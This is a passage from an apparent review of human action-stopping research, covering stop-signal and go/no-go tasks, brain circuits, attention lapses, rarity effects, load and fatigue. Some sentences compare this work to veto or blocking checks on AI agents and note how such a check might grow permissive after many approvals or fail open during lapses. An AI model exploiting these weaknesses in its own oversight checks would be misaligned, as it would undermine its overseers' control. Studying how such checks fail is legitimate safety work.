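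They argued mainly that an important signal engages the brake even when the task does not require stopping. In Chatham's experiment, the signal to respond twice also slowed the first response, as a brake would. They also argued that the areas Hampshire's group had measured in a 2014 study did not include the crucial part of the right inferior frontal cortex, which is towards the back.

Swick and Chatham (2014), in *Ten years of inhibition revisited*, had already objected that this account might be impossible to disprove. The area was also active on double-response trials that showed no slowing, and Aron's group proposed that the brake could have engaged on those trials without affecting behaviour. If the brake can engage without a detectable effect, almost any activity in the area is compatible with the account.

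Aron and colleagues replied that they would be wrong if disrupting the area impaired a person's ability to detect signals but left stopping intact. They pointed to patients who had to press a key for every digit except 3. Four of the six whose damage overlapped the right inferior frontal cortex made errors on at least 60% of the 3s. Two of them returned years later and again made many errors, but they had no difficulty when the task was to press only for the rare digit. This suggests that they could detect the digit but often failed to hold back when it appeared. This is better evidence for a brake than a scan showing activity, but it comes from two people.

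Evidence from the left side of the brain complicates the question further. Swick, Ashley and Turken (2008), in *Left inferior frontal gyrus is critical for response inhibition*, gave a go/no-go task to 12 people with damage to the matching area on the left. They had the most trouble withholding responses when no-go trials were rare. Aron and colleagues suggest that the damage may have affected memory for the verbal rule, such as "don't press for X", rather than the brake itself. That is possible, but it also shows how hard it is to tell from an error which process failed when a task needs several.

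Badre, a neuroscientist, points out a problem with testing the opposing claim, that one general network handles every kind of control. This claim predicts no difference between stopping and other tasks, and a small or imprecise experiment will probably find no difference even if one exists. Maizey, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Cortical and subcortical functional specificity associated with response inhibition*, ran a larger comparison and registered their main predictions in advance. When the same signal appeared, thirty people either stopped, made an extra response or ignored it, depending on the block of trials. Much of the frontal activity was common to stopping and the extra response, but one part of the right inferior frontal cortex, towards the front, responded specifically to stopping. The experiment supports some specialisation, but not in the part that Aron and colleagues had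 singled out in 2014.

### Starting a stop and carrying it out

Much of the dispute treats stopping as a single ability. In *Right inferior frontal gyrus damage is associated with impaired initiation of inhibitory control*, Choo, Matzke and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2003 lesion study with a method that separates trigger failures from slow stops. They tested 16 people with damage to the right inferior frontal cortex, 16 with brain damage elsewhere, and 32 healthy people matched to the patients by age and sex.

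People with right inferior frontal damage had trigger failures, in which the stopping process never began, on an estimated 16% of stop trials, compared with 3% for healthy people and 2% for patients with damage elsewhere. The usual calculation put their stopping time at 76 milliseconds longer than the healthy group's. When the model allowed for trigger failures, the difference fell to about 35 milliseconds, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 73. Some of the slowing in the 2003 study may therefore have come from trigger failures.

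The team also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. In healthy people, brief bursts of rhythmic activity follow a stop signal, first over the frontal cortex and then over the areas that control movement. Choo and colleagues interpret the frontal bursts as a sign that stopping has begun, and the later ones as a sign that the motor system has returned to its inhibited resting state. The patients lacked the usual increase in frontal bursts, but when a frontal burst did occur, the later bursts followed as normal. Damage to this area seems to interfere with starting the stopping process but not with carrying it out.

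The evidence for intact execution is less direct than the evidence for missed starts, because it depends on how the bursts are interpreted and on finding no difference between small groups. The experiment also doesn't establish whether the area specifically starts the stopping process or detects important events of every kind. Choo and colleagues point out that both could be true, because any striking event automatically and briefly inhibits movement. If so, it may be impossible to fully separate detecting a signal from beginning to stop.

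### Looking for the rest of the circuit

If the frontal cortex only starts the stopping process, the subthalamic nucleus and its neighbours should carry it out. Brain scans have given little support for this. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve activity, and the subthalamic nucleus is so small that its signal is hard to isolate. *The Subcortical Cocktail Problem* (de Hollander, Keuken and Forstmann, 2015) compared the locations reported in earlier studies with a detailed brain atlas and concluded that signals attributed to the subthalamic nucleus probably also came from the adjacent substantia nigra and surrounding tissue.

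Isherwood, Bazin and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Intra-Individual Networks of Response Inhibition and Interference Resolution using 7T MRI*, used a 7-tesla scanner, which can give sharper images of such structures than the scanners of 3 tesla or less used in many earlier studies. Their 37 participants did the stop-signal task and one in which they identified the odd number out of three while ignoring misleading positions and neighbouring digits. Both tasks activated the inferior frontal cortex, but parts of the proposed stopping pathways below the cortex were more involved in the number task. These structures therefore also help people choose between competing responses when no action needs cancelling.

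In a follow-up, *Multi-study fMRI outlooks on subcortical BOLD responses in the stop-signal paradigm*, Isherwood, Kemp and colleagues (2025) combined the raw scans from five stop-signal datasets, three of them recorded at 7 tesla. They expected the structures along the pathway to be more active on successful stops than on go trials. The right inferior frontal cortex was more active, but the evidence favoured no difference for several structures in the basal ganglia and was inconclusive for the subthalamic nucleus. The subthalamic nucleus was clearly more active on failed stops than on go trials, which is hard to explain if its activity makes stops succeed.

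The results also depended on how the team processed the images. Researchers often blur scans slightly to reduce noise. When Isherwood and colleagues applied a common amount of blurring, 5 millimetres, the substantia nigra and another nearby structure appeared to become active on successful stops, an effect absent from the less blurred images.

These findings weaken the imaging evidence for the circuit, but other methods still support it. Stimulating the subthalamic nucleus in people produces activity in the frontal cortex within one or two milliseconds, which suggests a direct connection. Electrical recordings show the nucleus responding during successful stops, and stimulating it on both sides of the brain can improve stopping in people with Parkinson's disease. fMRI tracks activity over seconds, but a stop takes about a fifth of a second, so scans could miss a brief signal that electrodes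 detect. Failed stops may also produce extra activity because people notice their mistake.

### Two models that divide the work

If several structures contribute to stopping, a theory has to explain what each one does. *A Computational Model of Inhibitory Control in Frontal Cortex and Basal Ganglia* (Wiecki and Frank, 2013) addresses this with a simulated network of nerve cells. The model's striatum contains Go cells, which represent evidence for each possible action, and NoGo cells, which represent evidence against it. Its subthalamic nucleus temporarily raises the amount of evidence needed for all actions alike.

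One of the tasks Wiecki and Frank simulated requires a person to look away from a light that suddenly appears. The light first activates the habitual response of looking towards it. When the network detects a conflict between this response and the rule, the subthalamic nucleus holds back all eye movements. The pause gives another frontal area, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, time to activate the NoGo cells for the habitual movement and then the Go cells for the correct one. To simulate the stop-signal task, they added a right inferior frontal area that drives the subthalamic nucleus directly and stops every response.

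With one set of parameters, the network reproduced the general pattern of many findings on behaviour, nerve-cell activity and brain damage. Wiecki and Frank did not try to match exact numbers, so the model shows that such a division of work is feasible, not that the brain uses it. The model also shows how the same error can have different causes. A person may look at the light because the pause came too late or because the rule was too weak to activate the right NoGo cells.

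Diesburg and Wessel's pause-then-cancel model (2021) divides stopping into two stages. In *Examining motor evidence for the pause-then-cancel model of action-stopping*, Tatz, Carlson and colleagues (2024) describe the pause as a fast suppression of the whole motor system that any striking event can trigger. The cancel stage is slower and suppresses only the action that has to stop. According to *Common and unique neurophysiological signatures for the stopping and revising of actions*, the pause takes effect after about 150 milliseconds.

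The model could reconcile the two sides of the dispute over the right inferior frontal cortex. If every important signal causes a pause, this region should respond to signals to count or press as well as signals to stop, even if it is part of a brake. A blocking check on an AI agent similarly pauses an action before the decision to allow or block it.

The evidence for the cancel stage is thin. Tatz and colleagues note that researchers have found few, if any, signs of it in the motor system, whereas the pause has a well-known sign, a drop in the excitability of muscles unrelated to the task. *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping* (2025) reports that this general suppression was enough to end the command to the muscles in two different tasks, without a separate cancel stage. Weber and colleagues write in their 2026 review that a cancel stage seems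 redundant if a pause can stop a movement by itself.

Supporters of the model have since proposed a "pause-then-retune" version, in which the second stage can either cancel the action or change it. This gives the second stage a function when the pause has already stopped the movement. It also makes the model harder to test, because more kinds of activity after the pause would count as evidence for it.

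### Four meanings of "separate"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "separate", which can mean that stopping has its own process in a model, its own brain tissue, its own inputs, or its own susceptibility to damage. Stopping can be separate in one of these senses but not in another, and the evidence for each is different.

A separate stop process is useful in nearly every model of the stop-signal task, but it need not be independent of the go process. In *Competing basal ganglia pathways determine the difference between stopping and deciding not to go*, Dunovan, Lynch and colleagues (2015) had 60 people watch a bar rise towards a line and press a key as it arrived. On 45% of trials the bar stopped early and they had to withhold the press. A model in which the stop process started from wherever the go process had reached fitted the results better than either the independent race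 model or the interactive race model. Stop trials were unusually common and participants could anticipate when to respond, so the same model may not fit best in the standard task.

The evidence that stopping has its own brain tissue is weaker. The frontal and subcortical areas involved in stopping also respond when people choose, count or change a response. The best evidence for an exception is the stop-specific area that Maizey and colleagues reported, but an area can respond more to stopping in one experiment without being dedicated to it. The pathways for going and stopping meet at the globus pallidus, so they are not fully separate.

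There is little reason to think that stopping has separate inputs. People detect a stop signal with the same eyes, ears and attention they use for the rest of the task, and a lapse of attention can cause a trigger failure. An engineer can separate a veto component's inputs more fully by showing it only the proposed command.

The best-supported claim is that stopping and going can be damaged separately. In the study by Choo and colleagues, people with right inferior frontal damage missed far more stops than their healthy counterparts, yet their average go response took about as long (633 milliseconds versus 654). If stopping were just harder and so suffered first from any injury, patients with damage elsewhere should have had the same problem, but they did not. Drug studies in rats also suggest that either process can be changed with less effect on the other, since the chemical messenger noradrenaline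 mainly affects stopping, while dopamine mainly affects going.

Damage to a brain area that detects important events could impair stopping, even if that area isn't dedicated to stopping. A person with this damage could still press keys but might fail to stop because they missed the stop signal. Researchers can investigate this more cleanly in an AI agent, where they can remove one component and leave everything else intact.

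## The go/no-go task: habit, rare signals and time pressure

A go/no-go participant who doesn't press the key when an X appears may have suppressed an urge to press, or may have read the letter and never had the urge. Both trials count as correct. The task therefore measures inhibition only if pressing is so habitual that participants start to press before they identify the stimulus.

Wessel (2018), in *Prepotent motor activity and inhibitory control demands*, tested which versions of the task create this urge. The experiment recorded scalp electrical activity during four go/no-go tasks that differed in how rare no-go trials were and how quickly trials followed one another. When a person prepares to press a key with one hand, activity over the two sides of the brain becomes uneven. On no-go trials where participants correctly did nothing, this sign of preparation appeared reliably only if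 the task was fast and no-go trials were rare.

Wessel also used a stop-signal task to identify a brain response that accompanies stopping, then looked for it in the go/no-go tasks. It was 75% weaker in the slow version with equal numbers of go and no-go trials than in the fast version with rare no-go trials. Many published experiments resemble the slow version. In Wessel's survey, about 40% of studies used equal numbers of go and no-go trials, and about 20% left more than four seconds between stimuli. Participants in these studies were mostly choosing whether to respond, with little urge to respond that they had to suppress. Error rates from the fast human task are therefore a poor guide to how often a blocking check with no time limit will fail.

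### The Sustained Attention to Response Task

The best-known fast version is the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), which Robertson, Manly and colleagues (1997) introduced in *Oops!* to study lapses of attention after brain injury. The participant sees 225 digits, one every 1.15 seconds, and presses a key for every digit except 3, which appears on 25 trials, or one in nine. The digits vary in size so that participants have to read them instead of watching for a familiar shape. The task takes 4.3 minutes, and the instructions give equal weight to speed and accuracy.

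Seventeen healthy people wrongly pressed for an average of 4.0 of the 25 threes (16%), compared with 7.6 (30%) for 22 people with traumatic brain injuries. Errors tended to follow a run of fast responses. Healthy participants averaged 377 milliseconds over the four presses before a correctly withheld response and 328 over the four before an error. They slowed to 363 after an error, whereas the patients hardly slowed.

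Robertson and colleagues interpreted the speeding up as a drift into automatic responding when attention lapsed. In the patients, SART errors were related to scores on two other tests of sustained attention, but not to those on tests of overriding a habit, such as the Stroop test. The team acknowledged that this didn't rule out a difficulty with inhibition.

In *The absent mind*, Manly, Robertson and colleagues (1999) pursued the attention account by comparing 15 people who reported many absent-minded slips in everyday life with 15 who reported few. On the SART, the first group averaged 8.3 errors and the second 4.6. When half of the trials were no-go trials and the task came in short blocks of ten, the groups averaged only 2.0 and 1.7 errors out of 25. Manly and colleagues argued that both versions required people to withhold a response, so the difference between the groups had to come from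 sustained attention. Wessel's results weaken this argument, because people feel much less urge to respond when go and no-go trials are equally common, and so have less to withhold.

### Inattention or haste?

Helton (2009) argued in *Impulsive responding and the sustained attention to response task* that the SART measures impulsive responding better than it measures sustained attention. A quick press is correct on eight trials out of nine, and the instructions ask for speed. Participants might therefore pay full attention and still accept some errors in order to respond quickly.

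*Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task* (Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2016) describes a model by Peebles and Bothell that switches between pressing as soon as anything appears and identifying the stimulus before pressing. A fast, correct press strengthens the first strategy, and an error strengthens the second. The model would therefore speed up before errors and slow down after them without any lapse of attention.

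After each of four go/no-go tasks, Wilson and colleagues also asked participants what they had been thinking about during the task. As no-go trials became rarer, participants made more errors and reported more thoughts about the task, but did not report more thoughts about other things. This is hard to reconcile with mind wandering as the main cause of errors, although a questionnaire after a four-minute task gives only a rough picture of attention during it.

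Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024) tested this more directly in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*. They showed each digit for only 50 milliseconds, then covered it with a pattern that prevented any further look. Some participants did the ordinary SART, while others did a reversed version in which they pressed only for the 3. In each version, one group could respond at once and another had to wait until 450 milliseconds after the digit appeared.

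Participants who could respond at once wrongly pressed for 38% of the threes in the ordinary task. In the reversed task, participants missed only about 6% of them. The threes were equally rare and hard to see in both tasks, so most of the errors in the ordinary task were probably not failures to notice the digit. Waiting reduced those errors from 38% to 26%. According to signal-detection measures, waiting made participants require more evidence before pressing but did not significantly change their sensitivity.

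Bedi and colleagues conclude that errors come mainly from a lenient criterion, which they call "trigger happiness". This explanation seems incomplete, because a change of criterion alone should leave sensitivity (d') the same in both versions, but in their data it averaged 2.7 in the ordinary task and more than 4 in the reversed one. Presses made before the participant had identified the digit could explain part of the difference. The 26% error rate after a wait is also surprisingly high, since 450 milliseconds should be ample time to recognise a 3 and cancel a press. Some of these errors may be lapses of attention, or the signal to respond may have triggered the habit.

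Shelat and Giesbrecht (2025) replied in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is likely*, drawing on two earlier studies. In one, Smallwood and colleagues measured a brain response that normally follows an important stimulus by about 300 milliseconds. This response was weaker when people pressed by mistake and when they reported that their minds had wandered. In the other, deBettencourt and colleagues asked participants to recall the colours they had just seen, and their memory was worse after errors on rare trials. Because an error might itself disrupt memory, the researchers also used changes in response speed to predict lapses and tested memory after ordinary go trials.

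This is good evidence that attention lapses during the SART, but it doesn't show that lapses cause most errors, and Shelat and Giesbrecht accept that errors have other causes. Seli (2016) argues in *The Attention-Lapse and Motor Decoupling accounts of SART performance* that the two explanations are compatible. Seli, Jonker and colleagues (2013) had already proposed correcting error scores for response speed in *Enhancing SART Validity by Statistically Controlling Speed-Accuracy Trade-Offs*. Without such a correction, a high error count could mean that a participant was inattentive or merely quick.

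### Rare signals and rare targets

People make more errors when no-go trials are rare. In another experiment by Manly and colleagues, 15 participants pressed on 13% of no-go trials when half of all trials were no-go, 26% when 22% were, and 33% when 11% were. Wilson and colleagues made only 5% of trials no-go, and participants pressed on about 70% of them, even though they knew in advance how rare these trials would be.

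Errors increased faster as no-go trials became rarer, and Wilson and colleagues suggest that the urge to press may strengthen abruptly once go trials pass a threshold, perhaps between 65% and 80% of the total. They tested only four proportions, which is too few to establish a threshold. An earlier experiment with simulated firearms found a similar pattern. Participants shot more friends when foes made up 89% of the figures than when foes made up half, but reducing the share of foes from half to 11% made no difference.

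Rarity also causes errors when there is no key press to hold back. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for targets missed 7% of them when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives these figures and lists similar results for driving hazards, baggage images and mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

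The usual explanation is a change of criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, so they make more misses and fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from distractors changes much less. In recent experiments on road hazards and abnormal blood cells, rarity increased this reluctance only when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. A long run of confirmed "absent" answers apparently teaches people to expect another.

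Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people searched for a T among Ls over 1,420 trials, and after a quarter of the trials they reported whether they had been thinking about the search. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses. But the participants received no feedback, which may have removed much of the usual change in criterion, so both explanations could be right under different conditions.

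The remedies also suggest that more than one process is involved. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses come from a habit of pressing the "absent" key too soon, and slowing people down should reduce those misses. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several measures, including forcing slower responses, without success. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

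A veto component with a fixed threshold cannot become more permissive in this way as bad actions become rarer, but a language model that sees its own earlier verdicts might. A long record of approvals could act like a run of confirmed "absent" answers.

### What hurrying does to the race

People respond sooner under time pressure, and the race model predicts that this alone will cause more failures to stop. In the earlier worked example, go times average 500 milliseconds and 21% of responses escape at a stop-signal delay of 200 milliseconds. If the participant hurries and the mean go time falls to 400 milliseconds, 58% escape. Stopping still takes 220 milliseconds, but it now finishes 0.2 standard deviations after the mean go time instead of 0.8 before it.

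A slower stopping process could produce the same result. If the mean go time stayed at 500 milliseconds and stopping took 320 milliseconds instead of 220, 58% of responses would again escape. The two causes give identical escape rates at every delay, so an experimenter could not tell them apart without timing the go responses.

Experiments that relax the time pressure fit the prediction. Errors fell when Bedi and colleagues made participants wait, and they cite earlier studies in which instructions to respond more slowly also reduced errors. In *Prolonging the response movement inhibits the feed-forward motor program*, Wilson, de Joux and colleagues reduced errors by making the response itself longer, having participants move a mouse cursor. By contrast, in a 90-second phone version of the SART in *Measuring Situational Cognitive Performance in the Wild*, participants made very fast go responses,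 averaging 285 milliseconds, and erred on about 65% of no-go trials.

In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues that varied the share of no-go trials, faster participants also made more errors at every share, with correlations between go time and errors from −0.48 to −0.76. But speed does not always reduce accuracy. Participants in the phone study became slightly faster with practice without making significantly more errors.

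Manly and colleagues reported both go times and errors for 14 people at three no-go shares, so we can roughly test whether speed alone could explain the errors. The last column of the table is based on two assumptions. The first is that withholding a press takes a fixed time, set separately for each group to match its errors at the 11% share. The second is that a person's go times have a standard deviation of 68 milliseconds, the average for healthy people in the original SART study.

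| Everyday slips reported | No-go share | Mean go time | No-go errors | Errors expected from speed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 11% | 379 ms | 12% | (starting point) |
| Few | 25% | 400 ms | 7% | 7% |
| Few | 50% | 419 ms | 3% | 4% |
| Many | 11% | 356 ms | 31% | (starting point) |
| Many | 25% | 371 ms | 28% | 24% |
| Many | 50% | 404 ms | 1% | 12% |

Slower responding accounts for nearly all of the improvement among people who reported few slips. Among those who reported many, it predicts 12% errors when half the trials were no-go, but they made only 1%. Frequent no-go trials seem to have helped this group in some other way too, perhaps by keeping the rule in mind or preventing the habit from forming. With seven people in each group and a borrowed standard deviation, the calculation can only show that speed plausibly explains much of the pattern, and probably not all of it.

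Go/no-go experiments cannot show whether hurrying also slows the stopping process, because they have no separate stop signal, and calculating a stop-signal reaction time requires the delay before that signal. The stop-signal task allows this calculation, but much of the relevant evidence comes from changing how often stop signals appear instead of imposing a deadline. In *On the Role of the Striatum in Response Inhibition*, 24 people aimed to respond at 800 milliseconds. They averaged 806 milliseconds when no stop signal was possible and 829 when one was. As stop signals became more likely, people responded more slowly and stopped successfully more often. The slower responses may explain the greater success without any change in the stopping process.

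The experiments that estimated stopping times gave conflicting results. Stopping was slower when signals were rarer in the 2015 study of impulsivity, but the cueing experiment that van den Wildenberg and colleagues reviewed showed hardly any such difference. Even in the 2015 study, go times changed more than stopping times, so most of the extra risk of failing to stop at a given delay would come from faster responding. The slower stopping might reflect lower readiness for a rarer signal rather than hurry.

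Testing this with a real deadline is further complicated because faster responses shorten the delay before the stop signal. In the worked example, cutting the mean go time from 500 to 400 milliseconds would make the tracking procedure settle at a delay of 180 milliseconds instead of 280. A delay of 180 milliseconds is in the range where Bissett and colleagues found violations of the race model, so an apparent change in stopping time under pressure could be an error in the estimate. A convincing experiment would have to impose the deadline, record go times and include enough longer delays to check that the stopping process itself had slowed.

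## Human stopping under mental load and fatigue

To stop an action, a person has to notice the signal, remember that it means stop, and cancel the movement before it finishes. Mental load or fatigue could interfere with any of these steps, and researchers cannot tell which from the error rate alone. The distinction matters for AI agents because a veto module may share only some of these steps with a person.

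### A longer list of forbidden items

Psychology students in Dublin did a go/no-go task in which the no-go stimuli changed from run to run. Before each run, they memorised one, three or five letters. They then saw 60 letters, one every 1.5 seconds, and had to press a key for every letter except the memorised ones. Only five of the 60 were memorised letters, so pressing became a habit.

The 19 students responded on about 30% of no-go trials even when they had only one letter to remember, and they made significantly more errors with five. They still remembered the letters. When asked afterwards, 18 recalled every list perfectly, and the other got one letter wrong.

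Go responses slowed as well, from 349 milliseconds with one letter to 502 with five. Errors increased even though slower responses should have made stopping easier, so the longer list must have delayed the decision to stop even more, or prevented it more often. Wrong presses were about 100 milliseconds faster than correct ones, which suggests that students sometimes pressed before they had finished checking the list.

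A follow-up experiment tested whether the load had weakened stopping in general. Two new groups, of 18 and 16 students, also had to withhold the press whenever the same letter appeared twice in a row. This rule stayed the same while the list grew, reaching eight letters in one group. Errors on listed letters increased with the length of the list, but errors on repeated letters did not change significantly. Students with eight letters to remember withheld the press for only about 40% of the listed letters. Some of their errors may have come from forgetting, since they recalled the whole list after only 22% of runs.

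Both rules required students to suppress the same habitual key press. If the load had used up a general capacity for inhibition, errors on repeated letters should have increased too. In the group with shorter lists, the change in those errors fell just short of statistical significance, so a small general effect is possible. The group with longer lists showed no sign of such an effect.

The experimenters suggested that letters a person is rehearsing attract more attention, which makes it harder to withhold a response to them. In support, they found that 20 other students took longer to switch tasks when the letter prompting the switch was one they were rehearsing. A simpler explanation is that checking a long list takes time, whereas spotting a repeat only requires comparing a letter with the previous one. Adding prohibitions to a veto component's instructions might similarly make each one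 harder to apply, even though the component could still block an action as easily as before.

The appeal of the action also affects how often people fail to stop. *Implicit food odour priming effects on reactivity and inhibitory control towards foods* describes a go/no-go task with pictures of food and objects. Participants made 43% more no-go errors under high mental load, or about two extra errors each. They made about four more errors on pictures of high-calorie food than on pictures of objects.

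### Stopping during a second task

When people do two tasks in quick succession, they usually respond more slowly to the second. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. Some think it happens because people can choose only one response at a time, while others think people can choose two at once but must divide a limited capacity between them.

Stopping is often not subject to this delay. In two experiments, participants did two overlapping tasks and sometimes had to cancel one response while still making the other. Their responses slowed as usual, but their stop-signal reaction times showed little evidence of slowing and were similar whether they were doing one task or two.

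*Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* describes a related result from a task in which participants had to cancel one response and make another. The experimenters varied how long after the stop signal participants learned which new response to make. When this information came soon after the signal, participants took longer to use it, but they were about as likely as before to cancel the old response. They seemed to delay the new response while they cancelled the old one.

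Memory tasks have given less consistent results. In *Is Inhibition Dependent on Working Memory Capacity*, participants responded to stop signals while holding information in memory. The researchers expected successful stops to impair memory, especially under a high memory load, but found no evidence that the two tasks interfered with each other. By contrast, *Working Memory Load Selectively Influences Response Inhibition in a Stop Signal Task* (2021) reports that a high memory load lengthened the stop-signal reaction time without affecting the go process. Differences in participants' memory capacity did not explain the slowing.

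Bissett, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *A dual-task approach to inform the taxonomy of inhibition-related processes*, combined the stop-signal task with a wider range of tasks. Stopping was consistently slower alongside two memory tasks. In one, the N-back task, participants compare each item with one they saw a few steps earlier. In the other, they have to forget some of the items they have just learned. Among the other tasks, matching shapes slowed stopping, but ignoring distracting symbols beside a target did not. Switching between tasks slowed stopping when a cue announced each switch, but not when the switches were predictable.

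Stopping slowed by a similar amount on demanding and easy trials of the other task. If the two tasks had competed for capacity from moment to moment, stopping should have been slowest on the demanding trials. Bissett and colleagues therefore attribute most of the slowing to the general context of doing two tasks. Perhaps people are less ready to stop when they also have to stay ready for something else.

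### Simple rules and changing rules

The ordinary stop-signal task has one stop signal, and its meaning never changes. Verbruggen and Logan suggest in *Evidence for capacity sharing when stopping* that such a stop may work as a "prepared reflex". The participant sets up the rule in advance, and the signal triggers the stop with little further thought. This would explain why stopping often shows no dual-task interference and why making the go task harder usually leaves the stopping time unchanged.

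Verbruggen and Logan ran four experiments, with 192 people in total, to see what happens when stopping requires a decision. Participants classified a digit or letter, and on a quarter of trials one of four signals appeared beside it. If the one valid signal appeared, participants had to cancel their response and report which side the signal was on. They had to ignore the other three signals and respond as usual. The valid signal stayed the same throughout for half of the participants and changed every four trials or every trial for the other half.

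When the valid stop signal was fixed, responses that people failed to stop were on average 43 milliseconds faster than ordinary go responses, as the race model predicts, but when the valid signal changed, they were 7 milliseconds slower. Even invalid signals slowed the go response, by 93 milliseconds when the valid signal was fixed and by 130 when it changed. Deciding whether to stop therefore interfered with the action already in progress, especially when the valid signal kept changing. Because these results violated the race model's assumptions, Verbruggen and Logan did not estimate how much longer stopping took.

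Invalid signals slowed participants more when the rule changed, and this extra slowing seems to come partly from memory. In two of the experiments, participants read a description of the valid signal, such as "RED CIRCLE", before each trial. In the other two, they saw the signal itself, which was easier to compare with what appeared later. A changing rule added 46 and 67 milliseconds to the slowing in the experiments with descriptions, but only 5 and 33 in those with pictures. The rule changed more often in the experiments with pictures, so the extra slowing probably came less from switching rules than from recalling the current rule or comparing the signal with it.

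Participants could have avoided some of this difficulty by stopping for every signal and then deciding whether to continue. Verbruggen and Logan expected this strategy to be more common when the rule kept changing. Response times suggested the opposite, although the researchers note that differences in interference could produce the same pattern even if the strategy was the same.

The prepared-reflex account fits the Dublin results, in which people kept following an unchanging rule as their memory load grew. It fits less well with the slower stopping that Bissett and colleagues and *Working Memory Load Selectively Influences Response Inhibition in a Stop Signal Task* reported when people also did memory tasks. Holding other material in mind might weaken the prepared rule, so the signal takes longer to trigger a stop.

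People might also miss more stop signals, and these trigger failures can make stopping look slower than it is. None of these experiments isolates the final cancellation of the response well enough to show that load weakens it.

### Ninety minutes at the wheel

Mental load affects a decision while a person is making it, whereas fatigue builds up over time. *Fatigue and Human Performance* (Behrens, Gube and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a measurable decline in performance from the feeling of being tired. A person may feel tired and still perform normally, or perform worse without feeling more tired.

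Researchers can tire people in a laboratory by giving them a very long stopping task. *Prefrontal Cortex Activity Predicts Mental Fatigue in Young and Elderly Men* used a two-hour go/no-go task with 5,400 stimuli, a fifth of them no-go, and pauses of only two or three seconds between 15-minute blocks. But long repetition also brings practice and boredom, which can change performance independently of fatigue.

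In *The impairing effects of mental fatigue on response inhibition*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2018) used a different task to tire people. Sixty young adults with driving licences first did a go/no-go task, pressing a key for green dots but not for red ones, which appeared in 20% of the 480 trials. Thirty of them then spent 90 minutes following a car on a simulated expressway and pressing a key whenever its brake light came on, about every 30 seconds. The other thirty watched nature documentaries. Everyone then repeated the go/no-go task.

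In the last half-hour of the drive, the drivers drifted more within their lane and closed their eyes more often. After the drive, they responded to green dots more slowly than before it, averaging 327 milliseconds, and missed more of them (3.8%). Neither measure changed in the group that watched documentaries. Wrong presses for red dots did not change significantly in either group.

Guo and colleagues nevertheless concluded that fatigue had impaired response inhibition. They suggested that wrong presses did not increase because the tired drivers had become more reluctant to press. But reluctance alone would have reduced wrong presses. Suppose a driver misses 2% of green dots before the drive and wrongly presses for 20% of red ones. If the driver becomes just reluctant enough to miss 3.8% of green dots, wrong presses should fall to about 13%. If they stay at 20%, the driver has also become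 worse at telling the dots apart, with d' falling from 2.9 to 2.6.

Brief lapses could explain the errors without any change in reluctance. A driver whose eyes close for a moment doesn't press anything, which counts as an error if the dot is green but as a successful stop if it is red. If such lapses occurred on two more trials in every hundred, wrong presses would fall only from 20% to 19.6%, a change almost impossible to detect with 96 red dots per person. In a fail-open veto component, lapses would let bad actions through instead.

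The drivers' slower responses should also have made wrong presses less common. Fatigue may have slowed the stopping process by a similar amount, but the go/no-go task cannot show this.

Guo and colleagues based their conclusion partly on scalp recordings of brain activity. After the drive, two brain responses to red dots peaked later than before, and the second was also weaker. This second response peaked about 380 milliseconds after the dot appeared, while the average press for a green dot came at 327 milliseconds. A person usually has to decide whether to press before that peak, so changes in the second response are only weak evidence of slower stopping.

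The unchanged average may also hide differences between drivers. Those whose later brain response weakened most tended to have a larger increase in wrong presses and a smaller increase in missed green dots, so some drivers may have become less cautious while others became more so. The correlation with wrong presses was fairly strong, at −0.57, but Guo and colleagues tested 36 correlations in only 30 people.

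The drivers were only moderately tired, rating their fatigue at 6.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 20. Guo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which no-go errors increased as people spent longer on a task, so their result does not establish that withholding a response is generally resistant to fatigue.

### Losing sleep

Sleep loss seems to have a clearer effect. Drummond and colleagues (2006) gave people a go/no-go task over two nights without sleep and again after recovery sleep. No-go errors increased after the first sleepless night and returned to normal with recovery.

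Lapses of attention may explain much of this. Lim and Dinges (2010) combined results from 70 articles on short-term sleep deprivation. The largest effect was on lapses in simple attention tasks, at nearly 0.8 standard deviations, while the effect on accuracy in reasoning tasks was small and not statistically significant.

The driving experiment suggests that lapses make people miss go stimuli, but lapses could also cause wrong presses. Which error occurs may depend on how deep the lapse is and how habitual pressing has become. People do nothing while their eyes are closed, but they may keep pressing out of habit when they are half attending to a fast, repetitive task.

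### A depleted resource, falling motivation or lapses

Some psychologists have explained fatigue by proposing that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. They call the resulting weakness ego depletion. A 2010 meta-analysis of 198 tests put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is substantial, but many of the studies were small.

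Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested whether using self-control on one task impairs it on the next, in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. One group pressed a key for words containing the letter "e", but had to withhold the press if another vowel was next to the "e" or one letter away. The comparison group pressed for every word with an "e". Both groups then did a task in which they had to ignore misleading information. The groups differed by only 0.04 standard deviations on this second task, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.15.

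Vohs and colleagues (2021) ran another large test, with 3,531 participants in 36 laboratories. The effect was again close to zero, at 0.06 standard deviations. The data were about four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of the size the researchers expected.

These results are strong evidence that a few minutes of self-control does not noticeably weaken the next effort. The demanding tasks lasted only minutes, so the results do not rule out effects of long work or lost sleep. Neither project measured stop-signal reaction time, so the results do not show whether fatigue slows the cancelling of an action.

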